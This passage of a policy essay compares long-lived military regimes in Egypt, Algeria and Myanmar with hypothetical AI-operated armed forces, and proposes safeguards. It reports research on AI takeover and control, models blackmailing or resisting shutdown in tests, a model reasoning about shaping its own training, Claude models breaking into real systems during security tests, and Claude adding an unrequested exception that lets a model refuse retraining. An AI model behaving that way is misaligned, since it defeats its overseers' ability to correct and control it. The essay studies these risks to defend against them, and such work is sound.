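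Nor can AI produce a crowd. Myanmar's Union Solidarity and Development Association could fill a stadium, even if many people came only because officials threatened them. The Iranian operation that OpenAI uncovered in October 2026 used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. It had more success placing nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. Both the comments and the articles were attempts to reach audiences that other people had built.

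The absence of a party would therefore be little evidence that a regime was weak. It would be more worrying if a ruler stopped courting his supporters after his forces became automated. Forethought warns that AI could replace even a coup leader's closest allies. It is especially concerned about institutions meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions, so keeping people in those jobs would be a sensible precaution even where a machine could do the work.

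### Reserved powers

Myanmar's officers had to write their powers into the 2008 constitution and fill a quarter of parliament to protect them. In an AI-operated force, someone would decide during development whose orders the systems obey and what happens when orders conflict. That decision could work as a reserved power that no parliament voted on. It would be easier to create than Myanmar's constitution and much harder for outsiders to read.

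Developers already make choices of this kind for civilian AI in model specs, documents that describe how a system should behave. Forethought recommends that these documents forbid helping with a coup and tell AI systems to follow the law, but it acknowledges that the law may be unclear exactly when it matters. In one of its scenarios, a military system is trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about which comes first.

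Myanmar's 2021 coup shows how hard it could be for an AI-operated force to follow the law, since people disagreed about whether the coup was legal. It would have had to decide within hours whether Myint Swe, the vice-president who signed the emergency decree, was really the acting president. If its developers had told it to defer to whoever held the office on paper, it would have helped the coup.

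Forethought therefore suggests rules that don't depend on a machine's reading of the law. Using large groups of weapons could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Alternatively, senior officers might be able to command the weapons only through human subordinates. More speculatively, Forethought proposes that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Rules like these would reserve powers for people other than the commander, but they are only as good as the method of choosing those people. In Myanmar, the commander-in-chief picked most of the council that would choose his successor.

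Human approval can also become a formality. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, is bringing AI into its forces quickly. It describes systems ranging from tools for sorting data to increasingly autonomous ones that shape how people make decisions. An officer who approves whatever a system recommends is acting roughly as Egypt's parliament does when it routinely approves presidential decrees.

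### Own income

AI-operated robots could replace the conscripts who work almost for free in the Egyptian army's businesses, such as its filling stations, but at present they would cost far more. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production.

A commander with enough computers could, however, make money from office and software work, by selling it as a service or using it to run state companies. Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, and companies pay specialists well for such work. The commander would need the income more than a general with an infantry army does, because he would also have large bills for chips, electricity and spare parts.

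Forethought compares the political effect to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or minerals are less responsive to the citizens they don't have to tax. Of the three countries, Algeria is already the closest to this because of its oil and gas revenue. If AI replaced oil, the money would not run out when oil prices fell, but it would depend on customers who could stop buying.

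A self-directed force could perhaps do the same work, but it would have difficulty owning the proceeds. Land, bank accounts and contracts need a legal owner, either a person or a company, and that owner could refuse to hand over the money. The force would therefore depend on people for its income, the area where Egypt's army is strongest.

The warning signs are familiar from Egypt, where Sisi has drafted a law to exempt Mustaqbal Misr from taxes and government regulations. An AI program that paid its own electricity bills, or whose accounts state auditors couldn't open, would deserve the same suspicion. Parliament could make the treasury pay for all the computing and electricity the armed forces use. Forethought also wants AI companies to disclose who uses their systems and with how much computing power, which would make a hidden business harder to run.

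### Managing officers

Egypt's rulers reward their generals with companies and land, while Algeria's leaders dismiss theirs every year or two. Both are trying to keep officers with troops from changing sides. In the AXRP interview, Davidson relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument in his book *Seizing Power* that coups succeed when soldiers come to believe that everyone else already supports them. A commander-controlled force would have very few soldiers to convince, so the commander could give up most of these measures.

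A ruler with an AI-operated force would still depend on the people who train, update and repair the systems. There might be a few hundred of them, and any one with the right access could be more dangerous to him than a colonel with a tank regiment. He would probably treat them much as Sisi treats his generals.

The ruler would also want to know whether the AI systems were reliable, and neither pensions nor arrests would help him find out. Researchers at OpenAI found that, late in one kind of training, a model's reasoning about what its graders would reward could become very elaborate. In some scenarios, they had trouble telling even whether the model thought it was being tested. Plotting generals are also hard to identify, but a ruler has more to go on with human beings, who have families and bank accounts.

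Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier could turn the whole force against them. Davidson gives two reasons why arms manufacturers have not staged coups: governments bought from several suppliers, and the weapons needed soldiers to operate them. A cautious commander might also want several suppliers for his own protection, much as earlier Egyptian presidents kept the intelligence branches apart. If he insisted on a single supplier that answered to him personally, he would be giving up a precaution that only someone very sure of his control could do without.

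In a self-directed force, the AI systems would have to manage one another. Copies of a single model might agree on everything, but models from rival companies might split into factions, as Algeria's generals have. There is no evidence for either outcome among systems that run an army.

### Surveillance and a divided opposition

It took many people to compile and read the files on powerful Algerians that helped Mohamed Mediène bargain with presidents. AI could do much of that work, and there is good evidence from China that it helps. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three co-authors, showed that local governments there bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

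That research dealt with one unusually capable state, and with technology older than today's language models. A later comparison of several countries, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), found that AI systems that help authoritarian rule shared features such as merged databases, gaps in oversight and links to military and administrative infrastructure, but did not correspond neatly to a type of government. Nor did they have to be very accurate or advanced. Egypt or Algeria could therefore use such systems now, without an AI-operated force. Myanmar's army would gain less, because it can't easily watch towns it doesn't hold.

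Whoever ran a system like this would have the kind of power Mediène had. In a commander-controlled force, that would be the commander, who would have no rival intelligence chief to fear. In a self-directed force, the AI would control both the files and the troops, a combination Bouteflika was careful to avoid until his last years. The warning sign is a single system that joins police, tax, health and military records. Keeping those databases under separate authorities, each with outside auditors, would make such a system slower to build.

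AI has been less successful at dividing people. Egypt's liberals and the Muslim Brotherhood had serious disagreements long before 2013, and the generals only had to exploit them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who was already criticizing the United States. NPR reports that in the October cases, false stories placed in established news outlets seem to have reached more people than networks of fake accounts. These operators were trying to aggravate existing quarrels.

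An AI-operated force might even unite its opponents. Many secular Algerians supported the generals in 1992 because they feared the Islamists more, and a commander could still win allies by promising to protect one group from another. Large numbers of people seem less likely to choose a self-directed force as their protector. If they did, they would probably think they were choosing the person who appeared to lead it.

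### Sacrificing the front man

Egypt's generals gave up Mubarak, and Algeria's gave up Bouteflika, when crowds were blaming the president more than the army. This worked because the army and the president were separate. If one commander controlled an AI-operated force, everyone might know that the machines obeyed him, and he could hardly sacrifice himself. He could use a president as Gaid Salah did, but AI would help him little with that.

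He would, however, have a new scapegoat. After a massacre he could blame a faulty system, publicly withdraw it and install another that took his orders in the same way. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts the reverse, with people serving as "human scapegoats" for what AI systems do. Both could happen in the same country, depending on who needed an excuse more.

A self-directed force would find it easier to discard a human president than a human army does, because it would lose nothing it cared about. His replacement would only need to look plausible. Candidates might be reluctant after seeing their predecessor's fate, but Egyptian and Algerian courts later acquitted several of the men who lost power, so a discarded president could still hope to retire in peace.

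There is no direct evidence yet of anyone using AI in this way. The best protection would be a record of every order, kept where the armed forces could not alter it. Forethought already recommends that AI companies log how people use their systems and review the logs for misuse. With such a record, investigators could check after a change of president whether the force still took its orders from the same source. Algerian marchers had to work that out themselves, and it took them several months.

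### Choosing successors

Sisi wants the Military Academy to train Egypt's future presidents, to try to settle in advance what kind of person will rule after him. The plan depends on a committee, a ballot and his own word. The commander of an AI-operated force would also need a successor. Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups warns that coup leaders might avoid this problem by leaving AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. But once a leader died, he couldn't settle disputes about what he had meant, and his heirs would still fight over who gave the systems new instructions. Few one-man regimes have long outlived their founder, and there is no strong reason so far to expect AI to make succession smoother.

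Self-directed systems would replace themselves by a different method. AI companies increasingly use their current models to help build the next ones, so a model's behavior during training could influence what its successors are like. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about this in tests that did not mention training or future models. In some transcripts, the model reasoned that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely later, and it considered this when deciding what to do.

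In the examples Højmark and Newman found, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. The goals are reassuring, but the ability is less so, because a model with other goals could protect them by the same reasoning. They suspect that the habit grew out of the model's efforts to work out what its training would reward. It is still far from a plan to choose a successor, and closer to an officer considering how a decision will look to a promotion board.

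Models may also influence their successors without trying. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behavior developers choose for current models may carry over into later ones by default. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their current guidelines as provisional, just as Myanmar's junta always described itself as temporary. The companies' intentions are different from the junta's, but in both cases a supposedly temporary arrangement could shape whatever replaced it.

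Højmark and Newman want developers to search the records of training runs for this kind of reasoning and publish what they find. Checking only the finished model would miss the period when the reasoning matters most. Forethought adds that different teams of people should control different stages of development, even when AI could do all of it. An army would have a similar problem if only its old officers trained the new ones, and many countries deal with this by letting civilians set part of the syllabus.

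### Foreign patrons

Egypt's army has had American weapons since 1979, and China's intervention probably kept Myanmar's army from losing more of the country in 2024. An AI-operated force would need foreign patrons at least as much, because none of the three countries makes advanced chips, and they would have to import most of the machines and much of the software.

A patron that supplied the software would also have more power than one that supplies aircraft. It could refuse updates or keep its own access to the system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists hidden back doors and instructions inserted by insiders among the ways someone might take control of an automated army. An Egyptian general can be fairly sure that Washington cannot turn his American tanks against him, but with imported autonomous weapons he would have to trust the supplier or pay for experts able to check the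 software.

Open-weight models could partly free rulers from dependence on a patron, because their makers can't recall them. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. A ruler who could download such a model would depend less on a patron for software but would still need one for chips.

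AI suppliers could use their position to prevent coups. Filan suggested that AI companies could refuse to sell to the countries most at risk, and Davidson added that they might instead sell systems that won't help a ruler remove the checks on his power. Davidson expects a refusal to sell only to delay the problem, because China will eventually sell its own AI. The history of military aid is also discouraging, since the American suspension after Egypt's 2013 coup did not last. Publishing contract terms would at least let outsiders see what a supplier had agreed to and whether it kept to the agreement.

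A self-directed force would have to find a government willing to deal with it, or deceive one. Min Aung Hlaing can visit Malaysia, but a civil servant still fills Myanmar's seat at the ASEAN summit. A force with no human leader would start from a worse position, and if it used a human to ask for help, the government it approached might well try to win that person over.

In the table, "easier" means AI would make the technique easier than it was for the three armies, and "unnecessary" means the force could mostly do without it. The verdicts are inferences, and they assume AI that can run most of an army, which no country has yet.

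| Technique | Commander-controlled force | Self-directed force | What could expose or block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian facade | Easier | Easier | Public tests of an off-switch by someone outside the chain of command |
| Ruling party | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | People kept in posts that elections depend on |
| Reserved powers | Easier | Easier | Published command rules, with approvers whom the commander doesn't appoint |
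| Own income | Easier | No easier | Treasury payment for all computing and power |
| Managing officers | Unnecessary, except for engineers | No easier | Several independent suppliers |
| Surveillance | Easier | Easier | Separate databases with outside auditors |
| Divided opposition | No easier | No easier | Exposure of invented personas |
| Sacrificing the front man | No easier | Easier | A record of orders that the force can't alter |
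| Choosing successors | No easier | Easier | Review of training records; separate human teams for each stage |
| Foreign patrons | No easier | No easier | Published conditions in supply contracts |

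## Are these three armies a better guide to AI forces than juntas that withdrew?

Most juntas had enough guns to stay in power longer than they did, so a force that can hold a country won't necessarily keep it. An AI-operated force might withdraw like those juntas, stay like the armies of Egypt, Algeria and Myanmar, or behave like some other kind of ruler. Which group is the better guide depends on why officers left or stayed, and on which of their reasons would apply to machines or to the person commanding them.

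### The case for the armies that stayed

Juntas usually collapse because of internal divisions. Officers care about their careers and their comrades, and in Geddes's account they would rather give up power than see one half of the army fight the other. AI systems have no careers or comrades of this kind, and if a single model ran every battalion, there might be no factions either. A force without these motives would lack the usual reasons for giving up power.

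The three durable armies show how much pressure a force can withstand once its internal quarrels are under control. Algeria's generals fought a civil war rather than accept an election result. Myanmar's endured sanctions, a bankrupt economy and defeat at the polls. On this view, any armed force would act as these three did if it didn't have to worry about splitting.

There is also a practical reason to use these three armies as the guide. People who wrongly expected an AI-operated force to cling to power would have wasted some precautions, but those who wrongly expected it to leave might not get a second chance. Anyone who took the departing juntas as a model would relax after an election, a civilian president and the troops' return to barracks, as many observers of Egypt did in August 2012.

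### The case for the juntas that left

Most juntas withdraw, and the usual advice for judging an unfamiliar case is to start from what normally happens. Sixty years of military domination is very rare, and the three armies that managed it had help that AI forces could not easily get.

Much of that help came from the armies' place in society. Algeria's army could claim to have won independence, and Aung San, Burma's national hero, founded its army. When Egypt's generals sent conscripts into Cairo in 2011, crowds embraced them because they were other people's sons. Geddes and colleagues cite Christopher Clapham and George Philip's argument that a military regime's stability depends on finding civilians who will accept a junior role in exchange for a share of the benefits. Drones have no families, villages or old school friends, so a force made up of them would have to recruit those civilians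 without existing ties.

An AI-operated force would also be harder to keep supplied than infantry, who can fight for years on rice and captured rifles, as Myanmar's rebels have shown. Anyone who withheld an AI force's chips, electricity or engineers could make ruling very difficult, and juntas have often left when ruling became too difficult.

Myanmar's army is a problem for this argument. It has little support in society, yet it still holds the capital, largely because China preferred to keep it in power. An AI-operated force that relied on foreign chips would answer to the government that controlled the chips, and that government might not want it to withdraw.

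### The case for strongmen and occupiers

Juntas and durable armies are both groups of officers, but an AI-operated force would have hardly any. A commander whom no colleague can restrain is by definition a strongman, and strongmen leave office quite differently from juntas. The table uses figures from Geddes and colleagues for regimes that ended between 1946 and 2010. A little over half of the personalist regimes had a leader with a military background.

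| Type of regime | Ended by force | Followed by democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Military, where officers can restrain the leader | about 43% | nearly 62% |
| Dominant-party | 64% | under 45% |
| Personalist | over 90% | 36% |

Strongmen hold on to power because they have more to fear from losing office than other officers do. They are also more likely to start a war than either juntas or civilian dictators, according to research by Jessica Weeks that Geddes and her co-authors describe. These wars can end their rule. Idi Amin's army invaded Tanzania in 1978, and Tanzanian troops took his capital the following April.

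A commander with obedient machines could worry less about a coup or an uprising, but would still be vulnerable to defeat abroad and old age. Forethought warns that very rapid AI progress might let one country dominate all the others, in which case its ruler would no longer have to fear invasion either. That could apply to the United States or perhaps China, but hardly to a country that imports its chips.

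A self-directed force looks more like an occupying power, such as Britain in Egypt. Britain invaded in 1882 to put down a revolt led by an Egyptian colonel and said it would soon leave. It kept Egypt's ruler and his ministers in place, put British advisers beside them, and expected any minister who rejected important advice to resign. In 1922 it declared Egypt independent but reserved four matters for itself, including defence. The last British troops left in 1956. So Britain had used a civilian facade and reserved powers in Egypt for decades before the Free Officers took over.

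Occupying armies are a poor guide to whether a self-directed force would leave, because they have a home country that can decide to withdraw them. Britain had other uses for its money and soldiers, and France gave up Algeria after three-quarters of voters in France had backed self-determination. A self-directed force would have no home country to recall it. In that respect it would resemble the Mamluks, slave soldiers whom an Egyptian sultan had bought and trained to be loyal to him. In 1250 they killed his son and took power. They kept up their numbers by buying and training more boys, often fought one another, and ruled until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517.

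### Losing control without a coup

All of these comparisons begin with somebody taking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their governments even if nobody seizes power and no AI system plots anything.

They argue that elections are the visible reason governments pay attention to their citizens, but that governments' dependence on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers may matter more. For example, a government can't badly mistreat the part of the population its security forces come from. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, these checks weaken.

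This could happen without anyone intending it. Governments would adopt AI because rival states were doing so, because it was cheaper, and because an AI they could control would not take bribes or build its own power base. Elections might continue, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

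If they are right, the idea of withdrawal would not apply, because there would be no junta to give up power and nobody for protesters like Algeria's to single out.

The growth of the Egyptian army's businesses supports the idea that control can shift gradually, one decree after another. The rest of the three armies' history fits less well. When civilians seriously threatened what the army held, as in Algeria in 1992 and Egypt in 2013, officers intervened openly and suddenly, with soldiers. Competition between states also seems too weak to support the argument. Burma's economy declined for decades, yet its rulers neither adopted better methods nor lost power to anyone who had. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, adds that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. A government that wrecked its economy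 the way Burma's did might not be able to pay for that improvement.

### Why officers went home, and whether AI forces would

Fear of a split would have little effect on a commander-controlled force, unless the commander bought systems from several suppliers to protect himself. The systems in a self-directed force might well disagree, but Geddes's game also depends on officers valuing the army for its own sake. AI systems that disagreed about how to run a country could have reasons to avoid fighting one another but no reason to stop running it.

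Officers who give up power can also return to their military careers, an option a strongman lacks. A self-directed force that stood down could expect its operators to switch it off, retrain it or replace it, which would put it closer to the strongman's position than to the officers'. A government could offer it something better, such as continued work under supervision, but nobody knows whether that would matter to it.

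Soldiers' reluctance to fire on civilians has ended several governments, and individual commanders can also limit repression locally. After Chile's coup in 1973, according to Geddes and colleagues, some regional commanders executed suspected leftists, while others kept applying the old legal rules and treated prisoners humanely. A few resisted a mission that General Augusto Pinochet, the junta's leader, sent to impose a harder line. The junta responded by moving repression to a central security service. Those commanders each made their own decision, whereas a force running one model would probably refuse everywhere or nowhere, so much would depend on how its developers had trained it.

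Fear of trial encourages officers to bargain for an amnesty while they are still strong, but it also keeps those responsible for the most deaths in office. The sole commander of an AI-operated force would feel this fear fully because he could not share the blame with a council. He would also have trouble trusting an amnesty, because he could not enforce it after giving up the machines. The threat of prison would not affect a self-directed force, and a promise not to delete it would be at least as hard to enforce as an amnesty.

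Juntas have also left because the public would not cooperate. Davidson says in his AXRP interview that this worked on Ghana's junta partly because soldiers are "continuous with the rest of society". They hear the public's complaints at home. A commander of AI forces would hear fewer complaints, and a self-directed AI force might not care about them.

Foreign pressure and defeat drove out juntas in Greece and Argentina. They would apply to both kinds of AI force, perhaps more than they did to officers, because these forces need chips and spare parts. Of the reasons juntas withdrew, this is the most likely to carry over to AI forces, but it depends on other governments applying the pressure.

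### Could training replace the wish to go home?

Many officers, such as Indonesia's reformists, leave politics because they think governing is not their job. Developers might be able to give AI systems a counterpart to this belief by training them to be corrigible, which means letting authorized people stop, retrain or replace them.

Training AI systems to accept correction would not make a commander-controlled force withdraw, because such a force already accepts correction from its commander. It could help only if it taught the systems to accept correction from courts or a parliament as well, even against the commander's wishes, and he would have a strong reason to remove that part. The training matters more for a self-directed force, but mostly as prevention, since a force in which it had worked would not be pursuing its own aims. Evidence about the training is therefore mainly useful for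 judging how likely such a force is, and whether people could still recall one in which the training had partly failed.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses fictional tests in which an AI could blackmail an engineer, sabotage a rival system or frame someone for a crime. In one, the company was about to shut the AI down, so the AI was in roughly the position of a general whom a new government wants to retire.

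Anthropic's researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but its rate of bad behavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The researchers produced the best examples by telling the model, among other things, to argue loudly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. Professional armies expect much the same of a general who disagrees with a minister.

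The training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits of other situations, so it may only have taught the model to pass the test. The researchers got better results by training a model on conversations in which the AI gave thoughtful guidance to a user facing a dilemma. That model did as well on the original test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it did best in the broader audit. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These gains survived later training.

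The models behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, and an army would give its systems new names and roles. In one transcript, a model that had received the advice training accepted its shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it through a legitimate process, but after a coup, people disagree about who the legitimate leaders are.

Other work from 2026 gives mixed evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems had public benchmarks, and there is no benchmark for whether a force will give back control of a country. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers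 and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical final training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they had trained on earlier. An inspector who saw only the final training could therefore be badly misled about a model's values.

Bad habits can also pass from one model to the next. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind traced a tendency to blackmail largely to the older model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of questions, removing them from the training data did not end the habit, but having a different model answer them did.

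The record outside the laboratory is worse. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times. The models were undergoing security tests without their usual safeguards, and a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. An AI-operated force could show the same willingness if ordered to secure the capital, which is also a narrow task.

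In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow settings. He also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so inspectors who read that reasoning will miss more.

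*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) offers a small anecdote about another weakness. Lundqvist reports asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents that would teach a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that let a model refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent, and in his tests the trained model never consented to objectionable retraining. One user's experiment proves little, but Myanmar's 2008 constitution shows what can happen when a force drafts the rules that are supposed to bind it.

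Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models seemed pretty well aligned to him but that he was still very worried about future ones. The 2026 findings fit that view. Training can carry over to situations very different from the training itself, which nobody could take for granted a few years ago, but it does so unevenly. Professional training has had uneven effects on officers too, leading Brazil's to give up power after 21 years but not Egypt's after 74.

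### Which comparison fits which force

Strongman rule is the best guide to a commander-controlled force. This is close to certain for who makes the decisions, because the two match by definition. It is a much less certain guide to how long the ruler would last. Strongmen have mostly fallen to force, and his machines would protect him from several kinds of it, so he would probably last longer than they did. The three armies are useful guides to the methods he would borrow, especially civilian presidents and income that parliament can't touch. The juntas that withdrew are a poor guide, because the people who made them withdraw would be missing.

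That judgment would change if the force needed several people's consent to act. For example, if three officers whom the commander could not dismiss each had to approve any large operation, he would have colleagues again, and Geddes's theory would apply to them. The judgment would change in a similar way if, during exercises, engineers successfully refused to update or restart the systems.

For a self-directed force, the three armies are a better guide than the juntas that withdrew, but only weakly, because the comparison depends on the force's aims. Nobody can know those in advance, and the force might be able to achieve them without governing. Still, few of the usual reasons for leaving power would apply to it, and an army that overrules its nominal president shows fairly well what such a force might look like from outside. Military occupation is a better comparison for how it would treat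 the population.

Juntas that withdrew would be a more useful guide in the first few years, when a determined embargo could still make an AI-operated force give up power. An embargo would become less likely to succeed as the force learned to make its own parts, which neither a human army nor an AI-operated force could do in Egypt, Myanmar or Algeria today.

Outside testers could produce better evidence about self-directed forces by giving a military system a goal and real control over equipment, then ordering it to stand down partway through, under a name and in circumstances its developers had not trained it for. They would need access to its internal workings as well as its written reasoning. If systems from several developers stood down reliably, even when this meant failing at the task and being replaced, training a system to accept correction would seem a fair substitute for an officer's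 wish to go home, and withdrawal would be the more reasonable expectation. If they complied only when the test resembled their training, the three armies would be a closer match.
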